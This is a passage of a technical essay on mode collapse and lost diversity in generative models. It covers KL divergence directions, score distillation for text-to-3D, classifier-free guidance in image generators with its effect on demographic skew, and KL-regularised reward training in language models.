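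The most probable output can even be better than a typical one. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. The average story has ten mistakes and only about one in 38,000 has none, yet the most probable story has none. Maximising probability removes spelling mistakes from the story and texture from a photograph because each of these details is improbable on its own, even though ordinary outputs contain many of them.

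### Peaks over coarse features and peaks over detail

The earlier example of the five birds treated the species as the whole output. Real systems return a particular picture, which can change which bird comes out as most probable. Suppose robins are still 40% of the birds and penguins 5%, but robins are spread evenly over a million different pictures, with all kinds of leaves and branches, and penguins over only 10,000, mostly against plain snow. Each robin picture then has a probability of 0.4 in a million, and each penguin picture has 5 in a million. The most probable pictures therefore all show penguins, even though the robin is the most probable species. Sharpening the distribution over pictures with an exponent of 2 would already make penguins more common than robins, by about three to two.

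The most probable combination of coarse features, such as species, pose and setting, tends to resemble a prototype, but the most probable set of pixels or whole token sequence tends to be of whatever kind has the fewest variations, and may resemble nothing in the data. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) points out that a picture's likelihood depends heavily on fine detail and exact pixel values. This may help explain why image models with more attractive samples often have lower likelihoods, a trade-off that *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) tries to overcome.

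Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, had to choose between the two kinds of density to generate unusual pictures. They found that a diffusion model's likelihood estimates didn't agree with human judgement, so they measured density among the features that a classifier computes, where pictures from sparse regions often had novel attributes. By this measure, ordinary samples from the model were spread much like real photographs, with most in the dense regions and a long tail of rarer ones.

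Practical systems that narrow their output mostly move towards the coarse peak. Their fit scores usually come from classifiers, embeddings or human ratings, which depend much more on what a picture shows than on its exact pixels. Most image generators also start from random noise, so the leaves and feathers still vary even when the content moves towards a standard robin. Common samplers don't maximise density, and Karczewski and colleagues never saw one return the extreme pictures that their own method found. The risk of reaching the fine peak is greater for systems that search for one best output, such as a translator that uses a very wide beam search or a method that fits one 3D object by repeatedly adjusting it to raise its probability.

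Even when only coarse features are counted, the most probable output is more standard than an ordinary one. Suppose a picture of a bird has ten independent features, such as its pose and the weather, and the most common value of each occurs 60% of the time. On average, a picture has the most common value for six of the ten. Only about one picture in 165 has it for all ten, but a system that maximises over these features returns that combination every time.

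## Mode-seeking divergences and the single object fitted to a prompt

Designers of generators often aim to make the distribution of outputs as close as possible to a target, such as the conditional distribution p(x|d). Even with this goal, the system may maximise rather than sample, depending on how the designers measure closeness and which distributions the system can produce.

### Two directions of one divergence

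The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let r(x) be how often the system returns the output x. The measure treats its two distributions differently, so there are two ways to apply it:

- reverse divergence: D(r‖p) = Σ r(x) ln [r(x) / p(x|d)]
- forward divergence: D(p‖r) = Σ p(x|d) ln [p(x|d) / r(x)]

The reverse divergence is an average over what the system returns. It is large if the system often returns things that are rare in the target, but outputs the system never returns add nothing to it. The forward divergence is an average over the target, so it is large if the system rarely returns something common in the target, and infinite if the system leaves out anything the target contains.

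In the example of the five birds, a system that returns only robins and sparrows, in the right proportions, has a reverse divergence of −ln 0.70, or 0.36. If it leaves out only the penguin, its reverse divergence is 0.05. The forward divergence is infinite in both cases.

A system that can't match its target therefore approximates it differently under the two measures. In the earlier example, half of all pets are cats and half are dogs. Suppose cats average −3 on some measurement and dogs average 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the system can only produce a single bell curve.

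| Bell curve | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs only (mean 3, standard deviation 1) | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Spread over both (mean 0, standard deviation 3.16) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Minimising the reverse divergence gives a system that returns only dogs or only cats, which is why people call this divergence mode-seeking. Minimising the forward divergence gives the wide curve, so people call that divergence mass-covering. But the wide curve produces too many outputs near the midpoint, with 25% lying within 1 of it, compared with only 2% of the pets.

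### When the direction matters

In the extreme case, a system can return only one fixed output. Then r(x) is 1 for that output and 0 for everything else, and the reverse divergence reduces to −ln p(x|d). For the five birds, this is 0.92 for the robin, 1.20 for the sparrow, 1.90 for the eagle, 2.30 for the ostrich and 3.00 for the penguin. Minimising the divergence therefore means choosing the most common output, here the robin.

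The forward divergence is infinite whenever the system always returns the same bird, because the other four then have zero probability, so it can't be used to rank the birds. It becomes finite if the system returns its chosen bird 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The robin then has the lowest value again, at 1.39, and the penguin the highest, at 2.98. So even a mass-covering divergence is lowest for the prototype when the system has to put nearly all the probability on one bird.

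Both divergences are zero when the system's distribution equals the target and positive otherwise, so if the system can represent any distribution, both have their minimum at the target. Minimising the reverse divergence perfectly then gives a sampler that returns the penguin 5% of the time, as the target does. People often miss this when they say that mode-seeking divergences cause collapse, meaning the loss of most of the variety in the target.

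Something else has to go wrong as well, and there are three main candidates.

- The system's output is restricted, as with the single bell curve or the single bird.
- The target is already sharpened, so even a perfect match to it returns too many robins. This is most relevant to language models, whose preference training usually includes a reverse divergence as a penalty.
- The optimisation is imperfect. If a flexible system starts out producing only cats, about one output in a billion lands as far along as the average dog. An average over the system's own outputs then gives it almost no information about dogs.

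### Fitting one object to a prompt

Text-to-3D generation is the clearest real case of a restricted output. Image generators learn from billions of captioned pictures, but no comparable collection of 3D objects exists. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for 3D training data with score distillation sampling, which adjusts a 3D object until an image generator assigns high probability to pictures of it.

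The object is a neural radiance field, a small network that gives a colour and a density for every point in space. Its parameters, θ, start at random values. Each round of the method then has four steps:

1. Choose a random camera position and light, and render a small picture x of the object.
2. Add random noise ε at a random noise level t, which gives a noisy picture z = αx + σε, where α and σ depend on t.
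3. Give the noisy picture and the prompt to the image generator, which predicts what noise is in it. The prompt also includes words such as "front view" or "back view" to suit the camera.
4. Subtract the real noise from the predicted noise, work out how each parameter of the object affects the picture, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference.

Poole and colleagues repeated this 15,000 times for each object, which took about an hour and a half. The gradient, which gives the direction of the adjustment, is:

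∇L(θ) = E[ λ(t) × (ε̂(z; d, t) − ε) × ∂x/∂θ ]

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise, λ(t) is a weight that depends on the noise level, and ∂x/∂θ is the rate at which the picture changes with each parameter. E is the average over cameras, noise levels and noise. The program steps against this gradient.

The difference between the added noise ε and the predicted noise ε̂ is useful because the prediction also gives an estimate of the clean picture, (z − σε̂)/α. This estimate differs from the rendered picture by σ(ε − ε̂)/α, so each step moves the rendered picture towards the image generator's estimate, given the prompt.

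The researchers first tried to minimise the image generator's own training loss, hoping to find a mode, but this didn't produce realistic pictures. The full gradient of that loss includes the derivative of the generator's prediction as a factor, which takes a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned at low noise. They dropped this factor to get the formula, then showed that the result is the gradient of a reverse KL divergence between noisy pictures of the object and the noisy pictures the generator would produce, averaged over noise levels.

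Poole and colleagues knew that the mode of a high-dimensional distribution can be far from a typical sample, as with the blank and cartoon-like pictures in the previous section. They hoped that working at many noise levels would help, but it seems to have helped only partly, since the results were often too smooth and too strongly coloured. The method also needed a guidance strength of about 100, far more than image generators normally use, which probably contributed to the strong colours.

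### Why this amounts to maximum likelihood

The reverse divergence can be split into two parts:

D(r‖p) = −E_r[ln p(x|d)] − H(r)

The first part of the divergence is low when the system returns probable pictures. The second part, which is subtracted, is the entropy of what the system returns, so more variety lowers the divergence. A system that could vary its output would have to balance the two, and it would do best by matching the target distribution.

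*Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that score distillation loses this balance. A given object and camera produce exactly one rendered picture. Adding noise turns it into a bell curve centred on that picture, with a width that depends only on the noise level. The curve's entropy is therefore the same whatever the object looks like. Only the first part is left to optimise, so the method fits the object by maximising the likelihood of each view separately.

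That leads to two kinds of sameness, the first of which is between runs. Poole and colleagues reported "few differences across random seeds", meaning that different random starting values gave much the same object, and suggested that this might be a fundamental consequence of the reverse divergence. Wang, Xu and colleagues' derivation gives a more exact reason, which is that the system fits only one object. It doesn't prove that every run must find the same object, though, since a search can stop at different local peaks.

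The other kind of sameness is between the sides of a single object. Photographs of cats mostly show the face, so a front view is more probable than a back view. Pushing each view separately towards high likelihood gives the object a face on the front, another on the back and perhaps more at the sides. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god.

A cat with two faces isn't in the acceptable set for "a cat", although each picture of it might be. An automatic score can miss this. Poole and colleagues tested simpler versions of their method by checking how often CLIP matched a picture of the object to the right caption. On pictures that showed only surface colour, the simplest version scored highest, even though its bulldog had several heads. Adding words for the viewpoint to the prompt improved the geometry but didn't solve the problem in general.

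### Restoring the variety

Several groups have tried to repair score distillation, and they disagree about which part is broken.

*ProlificDreamer* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the reverse divergence but optimises a whole distribution over objects instead of a single object. It also proves that adding noise doesn't move the optimum, because the noisy distributions match exactly only when the distribution of rendered pictures matches the image generator's. Score distillation sampling is the special case in which the distribution over objects is a single point.

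In practice, the program keeps a few copies of the object and trains a second network on pictures of them. This network's noise prediction replaces the real noise ε in the gradient, so the adjustment depends on how the generator's pictures differ from those the objects currently give. The results were much more detailed, and the method worked at ordinary guidance strength. When both methods were tested on flat images, with no 3D object, score distillation sampling still gave smooth, oversaturated pictures, so the 3D representation didn't cause those faults.

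However, limited computing power restricted them to at most four copies, and most of their experiments used one. Four objects can carry at most 2 bits of variety, about as much as the species alone in the bird example, leaving none for pose or plumage. With one copy, as Wang, Xu and colleagues point out, the entropy is constant again and the method reverts to maximising likelihood.

Wang, Xu and colleagues instead restored an entropy term that a single object can affect. They pool the views from all cameras and reward variety across them. A head with the same face on every side scores lower than one with a face, two profiles and a back, because its pooled views are hardly more varied than a single view.

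People judged whether each method's objects for 120 prompts were successes. Score distillation sampling succeeded for 15% of prompts, ProlificDreamer's method for 19%, and the version with the restored entropy for 56%. The strength of the entropy term has to be moderate. At zero strength the extra faces came back, and at full strength they disappeared but the textures became less realistic.

This is a large improvement, but it concerns variety between the sides of one object. Ten runs of the improved method for "a cat" might still produce ten almost identical cats, each with one face.

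Xu, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024) aim for variety between runs in *Diverse Score Distillation*. Their method is based on a common image sampler, which draws random noise once and follows a fixed path from it to a finished picture, so different starting noise gives a different picture. Score distillation sampling draws fresh noise at every step, so nothing ties a run to any particular picture. Xu and colleagues instead draw the starting noise once for each object and keep it throughout, so that the views follow paths from that noise.

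For flat images, with matching step sizes, this gives exactly the same pictures as the ordinary sampler. An optimiser can therefore produce a sample if someone first chooses its destination at random. For 3D objects the match is only approximate, because the views have to be consistent with each other, so they can't all follow their own paths perfectly.

Xu and colleagues also measured variety on 15 prompts. They used LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, to compare different objects made for the same prompt and seen from the same camera position. They measured quality with FID, where lower is better. FID compares the pictures as a group with a reference set, here ordinary samples from the image generator.

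| Method | Difference between objects (LPIPS) | Distance from ordinary samples (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Score Distillation via Inversion | 0.241 | 248.0 |
| Score distillation sampling | 0.270 | 270.8 |
| ProlificDreamer | 0.334 | 269.2 |
| Diverse Score Distillation | 0.401 | 251.4 |

Score Distillation via Inversion, an earlier method that computes suitable noise from the current picture, has the best FID but the least variety. Sharper, more realistic objects can evidently be just as repetitive as smooth ones. Diverse Score Distillation has by far the most variety, with only slightly lower quality.

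A further test supports the explanation in terms of paths. When Xu and colleagues went back to using fresh noise at every step and changed nothing else, variety fell from 0.401 to 0.333.

It is harder to say how close 0.401 comes to a faithful sample, because the comparison has no LPIPS figure for ordinary image samples and LPIPS rises with any visible difference, including differences that real objects don't show. Diverse Score Distillation still produced objects with several faces when it used Stable Diffusion, but not after the researchers switched to an image model trained on several views of each object. This suggests that variety between runs and consistency between views are separate problems with different solutions.

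*Dive3D* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the lack of variety to the KL divergence itself. It replaces the KL divergence with a measure that compares the direction and steepness of the rise in log-probability at each point under the two distributions. For the prompt "a realistic Japanese building", the KL version kept producing red and blue towers among green trees on a sunny day. The version with the new measure also produced pavilions and houses, some in snow and some at night.

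The pictures are persuasive, but Bai and colleagues report no diversity score. Dive3D scored best on a benchmark of 110 prompts, but the benchmark measures qualities such as texture and agreement with the prompt, and that version also used a reward for human preference. The diagnosis is also too simple, because an unrestricted system has the same optimum under the KL divergence as under any other measure that is zero only for a perfect match. Replacing the KL divergence may well lead a restricted system to a better compromise, or make the search easier, but it doesn't remove the restriction.

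### Seeking the mode on purpose

All these repairs are based on the assumptions that score distillation finds modes and that finding them is the problem. Thamizharasan, Chatzis and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking*, dispute the first assumption. They ran score distillation on simple two-dimensional data, where they could calculate the true probabilities, and found that it often missed the modes and settled in places with hardly any data. They therefore set out to find the modes properly.

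Their method uses an older technique called mean shift, which averages the samples in a window around the current point, moves to that average and repeats. Each move goes uphill on a smoothed version of the distribution until the search reaches a peak. Collecting enough nearby pictures to average would take far too much computation, so the program uses the image generator to produce a single sample that is both probable and close to the current picture, then moves towards it. The window narrows as the search goes on.

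This and the maximum-likelihood result can both be right, because score distillation maximises the likelihood of noisy pictures, and noise moves the peaks. In the pets example, adding noise with a standard deviation above 2.83 merges the cats' peak and the dogs' peak into one at the midpoint, where there are almost no animals. A method that averages over many noise levels could easily settle at a point that is a peak only after blurring. "Mode-seeking" is therefore a loose description of score distillation, although the method does maximise a likelihood and lose variety.

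In the two-dimensional tests, mean-shift distillation, which finds the real peaks, had high precision but much lower recall. Precision is the share of outputs that land where there is data, and recall is the share of the data that the outputs cover. On a branching, fractal-like pattern, with an exact formula in place of a trained network, mean-shift distillation had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.33. An ordinary sampler had 0.97 and 0.93, and score distillation sampling had 0.08 and 0.03. On a pinwheel-shaped pattern, mean-shift distillation had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of only 0.01.

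For 2D images generated from text prompts, Thamizharasan and colleagues report an FID of 114 for mean-shift distillation, compared with 130 for ProlificDreamer's method and 199 for score distillation sampling. Mean-shift distillation's images also matched their prompts best among the distillation methods, though ordinary samples from the image generator matched much better. FID reflects both realism and variety, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from each. The researchers compared 3D objects only by eye, and the mean-shift objects do look more realistic.

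## Guidance in image generators: more fit, less variety

An image generator can start from new random noise for every picture, so it could in principle return a faithful sample of what a prompt allows. But nearly all text-to-image systems add guidance, which pushes each picture further towards the prompt. Guided pictures match their prompts better but are more alike.

### How guidance works

At each step of a diffusion model, a network predicts the noise in the current picture and the program removes part of it. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise, but deterministic samplers don't, so their starting noise determines the whole picture.

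If the network also receives the prompt and its predictions are perfect, its pictures are samples from p(x|d). Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that in practice, even with large models, sampling this way tends to produce incoherent pictures that do not match the prompt, and that the reasons are unclear.

An early remedy used a separate classifier to steer each step towards pictures it could label correctly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do without the classifier. They deleted the label from a random 10% or 20% of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each step, the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the predictions:

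ε̃ = ε̂(z) + w × [ε̂(z; d) − ε̂(z)]

Here z is the noisy picture, ε̂(z) is the unprompted prediction, ε̂(z; d) is the prompted one and w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged. Above 1 the sampler goes past the prompted prediction, away from the unprompted one. If the unprompted prediction for a pixel is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, a strength of 3 gives 0.5.

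If the predictions made with and without the description were both perfect, then by Bayes' rule their difference would point along the gradient of log p(d|z), where p(d|z) is the probability that the description d is true of the noisy picture z. Guidance therefore pushes towards pictures that are distinctive of the description, as a classifier would.

Ho and Salimans measured the effect on photographs from 1,000 labelled classes. Their FID scores compare the generated pictures with real photographs, and lower is again better. The Inception score is higher when a classifier can label the pictures confidently.

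| Guidance strength (w) | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 21.5 | 421 |

A small amount of guidance brings the pictures closer to real photographs, so it must be correcting some of the network's errors. More guidance makes the pictures easier to recognise but less like the collection of real photographs. They also become less varied, and their colours more saturated.

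### What the usual formula predicts

People often say that guidance samples from this distribution:

p_w(x|d) ∝ p(x|d)^w × p(x)^(1−w) ∝ p(x) × p(d|x)^w

In the earlier example, the neck lengths of wading birds have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose wading birds are so rare that the bell curve for other birds, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, can stand for birds in general. The formula then gives another bell curve, with mean 8w/(3w + 1) and standard deviation 1/√(3w + 1). As w goes from 1 to 3 to 10, the mean rises from 2.00 to 2.40 to 2.58, and the standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.32 to 0.18.

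The outputs therefore become exaggerated and more alike. Short necks disappear first. About 16% of wading birds have a neck shorter than 1.5, but only 0.2% of the outputs do at w = 3.

Sharpening p(x|d) with an exponent of 3 would also narrow the spread, to 0.29, but it would leave the centre at 2.00. The exaggeration comes from the other factor, p(x)^(1−w), which gives less weight to necks that are common among birds in general. As w grows, the centre approaches 2.67, the most distinctive neck length.

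However, the formula predicts no loss of variety when each output either fits the description or doesn't, because p(d|x) is then the same for every output that fits. In the five-bird example, robins would stay at 40% at every guidance strength.

### Why real guidance does something else

The formula describes clean pictures, but the sampler works on noisy ones. To sample from the formula's distribution, it would have to follow noisy versions of that distribution. Guidance instead combines noisy versions of p(x|d) and p(x), which gives a different result.

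Bradley and Nakkiran solved a simple case exactly, in which both distributions are normal with mean 0, and the variance is 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. At w = 3, the formula gives a variance of 0.50, a guided sampler that adds fresh noise gives 0.39, and a deterministic one gives 0.25. At w = 10, the three variances are 0.18, 0.11 and 0.002.

For the wading birds, the same method with a deterministic sampler at w = 3 gives outputs centred on 3.00 with a spread of 0.13, so the average output has a longer neck than 98% of wading birds. At w = 10 the centre is 2.80 and the spread is 0.001, so the outputs are practically identical. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports a mismatch with the formula, in a worked example for generators that fill in masked tokens instead of removing noise.

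In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) studied the case where the formula predicts no change. Their two categories occupy separate intervals on a line, so every clean output belongs to its category with certainty. They proved that strong guidance nevertheless moves almost all the outputs close to the edge of the chosen interval that is farthest from the other category. This can happen even if p(x|d) peaks somewhere else.

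This happens because enough noise makes the two categories overlap, so a noisy output near the boundary could have come from either. Noisy outputs further from the boundary are better evidence for the prompt, so guidance pushes outputs away from it, even though moving a clean output further out doesn't improve its fit. Chidambaram and colleagues call the results "archetypes", but in the terms used earlier they are closer to caricatures than to prototypes.

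Categories shaped like bell curves have no edge at which the outputs would stop. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that when the two curves have equal spread, the outputs keep moving outwards as guidance gets stronger, at least as fast as the square root of the guidance strength. This matches the earlier finding that no neck length is the most distinctive when the spreads are equal.

The proof also suggests why very strong guidance distorts pictures. On its way to the edge, the noisy output first leaves the range of the data and then comes back. The network's predictions are least reliable outside that range, and Chidambaram and colleagues give an example in which a small error stops the output from returning.

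Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, saw the same movement in small networks trained on one-dimensional data, where guided outputs curved away from the boundary between the two categories. They also tried the older method with two different classifiers, using the same diffusion model and starting noise. The paths changed completely, and with the cruder classifier many outputs landed in the wrong category at w = 1. Guided outputs therefore depend heavily on what the score measures.

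Zhao and Schwing think this is also why guided pictures look better. Near a boundary, features of different categories are mixed and hard to learn, so pictures from there are often ambiguous or malformed. Staying away from the boundary avoids these failures but also loses unusual members of a category that lie near it, such as a wading bird with a short neck.

### Collapse towards one picture, within limits

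The analyses so far mostly treat everything the prompt allows as a single cluster, but real prompts allow several, such as foxes facing left and foxes facing right. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for a case with many clusters.

Theorists usually assume that the unprompted distribution has many clusters and that a prompt selects one of them. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that unprompted pictures are much worse than prompted ones, which suggests that the network models pictures in general only roughly. They therefore treat the unprompted distribution as a single bell curve and the prompted one as several clusters around it. All the clusters have the same spread and lie at the same distance from the curve's centre, measured in units of that spread.

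Guidance then has two effects:

- Magnification: each cluster moves outwards, to w times its original distance from the centre. Whatever sets the cluster apart becomes exaggerated.
- Concentration: the outputs are skewed towards one particular picture, the one that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero.

Outputs concentrate because the sampler starts from ordinary noise, while the magnified clusters would appear in full only if that noise had w times its normal variance. The sampler therefore under-represents outputs that need a large starting value. The exact weight on an output is proportional to exp(−(w − 1)s²/2w), where s is the size of the starting value that leads to it. The coefficient (w − 1)/2w is 0 at w = 1, 0.33 at w = 3 and 0.45 at w = 10, and it never reaches 0.5, so the pull towards the zero-noise picture has a limit.

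Pfrommer and colleagues tested the model on two text-to-image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the much newer FLUX-Klein-9B, and on networks they had trained on labelled photographs. They made 10,000 pictures for each prompt or class at each guidance strength, using the same starting noises throughout. They grouped the pictures made at w = 1 into clusters and followed each cluster as guidance increased. The clusters moved in the predicted direction and showed no net movement in randomly chosen directions. At high strength they were also skewed inwards, as the model predicts.

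The picture generated from zero noise was harder to study, because starting from exactly zero often gave flat or striped images. The researchers instead removed only the coarse patterns from the starting noise, because those patterns determine the layout. The generator then produced what the paper describes as a canonical, centred composition. This is the "prototypical" picture towards which the others should collapse, although the experiments didn't compare it with human ratings of typicality.

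The most informative test, run only on FLUX-Klein-9B, used prompts that leave open a choice between two options, such as which way a subject faces or what colour a flower is. From 54 candidate prompts, Pfrommer and colleagues kept the 29 for which the rarer option made up at least 15% of pictures at w = 1. For each prompt, they made pictures from the same 512 starting noises at strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12, and a vision-language model labelled the results. To predict which option would become more common, they made eight pictures at w = 12 without the coarse noise, and gave a prediction only if all eight showed the same option.

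The paper highlights five prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two options at w = 1. For these prompts, the predicted option's share grew with guidance strength, though the other option still appeared at w = 12. These five had the largest increases among the evenly split prompts, so they don't show how big the effect usually is. The prediction was also easier to get right than it could have been, because it was based on eight pictures made at the strongest setting. But the starting noises and the network were the same at every strength, so guidance must have caused the change.

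For two well-separated clusters in one dimension, the exact solution leads to a simple rule. A cluster with a share s at w = 1 has this share at strength w:

Φ(√w × Φ⁻¹(s))

Here Φ(u) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below u. A cluster with half the pictures keeps half at every strength. At w = 12, a cluster with 55% rises to 67%, and one with 60% rises to 81%. This fits the general pattern in the experiment, where one option's share grew and the other option did not disappear.

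It also shows that the limit on the pull doesn't guarantee a rare option any fixed share. As w grows, the pull levels off but the clusters keep moving apart, so any share above one half approaches 100%. The bound on collapse is therefore reassuring only about ordinary guidance strengths.

Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that giving the prompted clusters and the unprompted distribution the same spread is unrealistic. Pictures in general should vary far more than pictures of a fox.

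### When the variety disappears

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, used a similar model to find out when the variety disappears during sampling, which they divide into three stages.

1. Early on, noise hides the separate clusters and only their average is visible. Guidance pulls every picture towards an exaggerated version of that average, which lies nearer to the larger clusters.
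2. As the noise falls, the clusters separate, and each picture moves towards the one whose region it is in. In a case with two clusters, Jin and colleagues proved that the weaker one keeps a region of its own, and that this region doesn't depend on the guidance strength. Few pictures end up there, however, because the early pull has already carried most of them elsewhere.
3. At the end, guidance draws the pictures within each cluster closer together, so they lose differences in fine detail.

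The weaker cluster still exists, and a picture that reaches its region will stay there however strong the guidance is. This suggests that a different schedule could recover the lost variety without retraining the network.

Jin and colleagues tried this with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". With strong guidance throughout, or only at the start, most of the bathrooms had large windows and cool colours. Weak guidance at the start gave more varied layouts and colours. To test the last stage, they made small changes to a half-finished picture of a futuristic city and completed each version. The mean squared difference between the results was 0.0025 with strong late guidance and 0.0103 when guidance stayed weak.

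These are examples, and the paper's overall diversity score is less clear evidence. With constant guidance and ten sampling steps, the score was 1.07 at w = 3 and 1.08 at w = 9, so it showed no loss of diversity. This may be because strong guidance with so few steps produces distorted pictures, which differ from each other in unwanted ways. A schedule that went from weak to strong and back to weak scored 1.22 at w = 9. With 20 steps the gap was smaller, at 1.23 for the schedule and 1.20 for constant guidance, but the scheduled pictures still scored higher on a measure of human preference.

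### Pictures of people

A prompt such as "a portrait of an engineer" leaves open the person's sex, age and skin colour. If a generator nearly always returns a young man, there are several possible causes, and only some involve maximising fit to the prompt.

The training pictures of engineers may show mostly men. The captions may also skew what the word "engineer" means, as with the yellow bananas, if people write "female engineer" for a woman but just "engineer" for a man. In either case, a sampler that reproduced the data perfectly would also return mostly men, because the bias is already in the data. To show that pushing for fit makes the bias worse, we need to find a skew beyond the one in the data. The simplest test is to compare the same network at w = 1 and at its usual guidance strength.

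Suppose men are 60% of the people in some job, but 70% of the pictures that go with its name. If the trained network reproduces the 70% exactly and men and women form two well-separated clusters, the rule from Pfrommer and colleagues' model gives these shares:

| Guidance strength (w) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 82% | 18% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |

At w = 3, the share of men in the generator's pictures is 22 percentage points higher than in the job itself. Ten of those points come from the data and twelve from guidance. A study that compared the pictures only with employment statistics would measure the 22-point gap but would not show how much came from each source. The split matters because lowering the guidance strength can remove only the twelve points that come from guidance.

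The usual formula predicts a bigger change in this model, to 93% men at w = 3. The sampler therefore preserves more variety than the formula predicts here, though it preserved less for the wading birds.

These shares are calculated and may be far off for real people. Pfrommer and colleagues' two-way prompts covered things like direction, colour and time of day. Sex and age also affect a picture in many ways at once, so they may not form two neat clusters. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, because both this model and the early stage that Jin and colleagues describe favour whichever group is already larger.

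Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* that, when a prompt is underspecified, Stable Diffusion 3 draws people with nearly the same appearance in nearly the same scene, whatever the starting noise. They attribute this to guidance, which they say concentrates the pictures on a "narrow visual prototype". When they adjusted the starting noises as a group to make the pictures differ as much as possible, without changing the network or the sampler, the pictures varied in identity, clothes, viewpoint and setting. The network had therefore learned this variety, but ordinary sampling was failing to produce it.

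This rules out the simplest version of the data explanation, in which the network learned only the stereotype. It doesn't show how much of the sameness comes from guidance, though, because Lee and colleagues changed the starting noise and not the guidance strength. A set of images made as varied as possible is also not a fair sample, since it may show rare kinds of people more often than they occur.

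Their test on artificial data shows the effect on minorities more clearly. Eight inner clusters held 80% of the data and eight outer ones held the other 20%, but guided samples covered only the inner clusters. When Ho and Salimans introduced the method, they warned that reducing variety could do harm where some groups are already underrepresented in the data.

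## Language models: how small preferences decide between equally good answers

A language model chooses each token at random, in proportion to its probabilities, so it could give a different answer every time. Yet the model in Zhang and colleagues' example produced the same coffee joke five times in a row. The usual explanation is how developers train these models. They start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it first on example answers and then to give answers that earn a high reward. The reward is a number that comes either from a second network trained on people's choices between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

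### What reward training aims for

If developers trained on reward alone, the model could drift towards any text that happened to score well, including nonsense. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before reward training. The usual objective is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β × D(π‖π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference model, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. D is the reverse KL divergence from the discussion of 3D objects. To find the distribution with the highest J, define:

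G(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes G sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β ln[G(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels out:

J(π) = β ln Z − β × D(π‖G)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals G. So G is the best possible distribution, and reward training is an attempt to match it. For any two answers a and b, the formula gives:

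G(a)/G(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β)

Suppose somebody asks a model to name a bird, and the reference model gives the five birds from the earlier example in their usual shares. If all five earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, so the shares stay the same however strong the penalty is, and the robin remains eight times as likely as the penguin.

A slight difference in reward changes this completely. The table shows the effect at β = 0.01 when the penguin's reward is slightly higher than that of the other four birds.

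| Extra reward for the penguin | Robin | Penguin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 13% |
| 0.021 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.9% |

An extra 0.1 of reward makes the penguin about 22,000 times likelier relative to the robin. At β = 0.001 the factor would be more than 10⁴³. The effect depends only on the size of the reward gap relative to β, so the same β is a much weaker penalty if rewards run from 0 to 15 than if they run from 0 to 1. A scoring network will also almost never give two answers exactly the same score. When many answers are equally good, tiny differences in score can therefore decide which one the model gives, and it may not be the most familiar one.

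The penalty in this formula keeps the probability of every answer that the reference model could give above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents collapse. But in the last row of the table the robin appears about once in 2,750 answers, so the model would look collapsed to a user.

### A narrow target under either penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this optimum in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that the loss of variety results from the objective itself. More computing power or a better training method would only bring the model closer to a narrow target.

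An obvious remedy would be to use the forward divergence as the penalty, since people describe it as mass-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues worked out the optimum for that case too:

G(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their old ratio. If the penguin earns 0.1 more at β = 0.01, it gets 91% and the robin gets 4%. This is less extreme than under the reverse divergence because the ratio no longer grows exponentially with the reward gap. At β = 0.001, however, the penguin's share rises to 99%. The later version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), makes the general claim for both penalties when they are weak.

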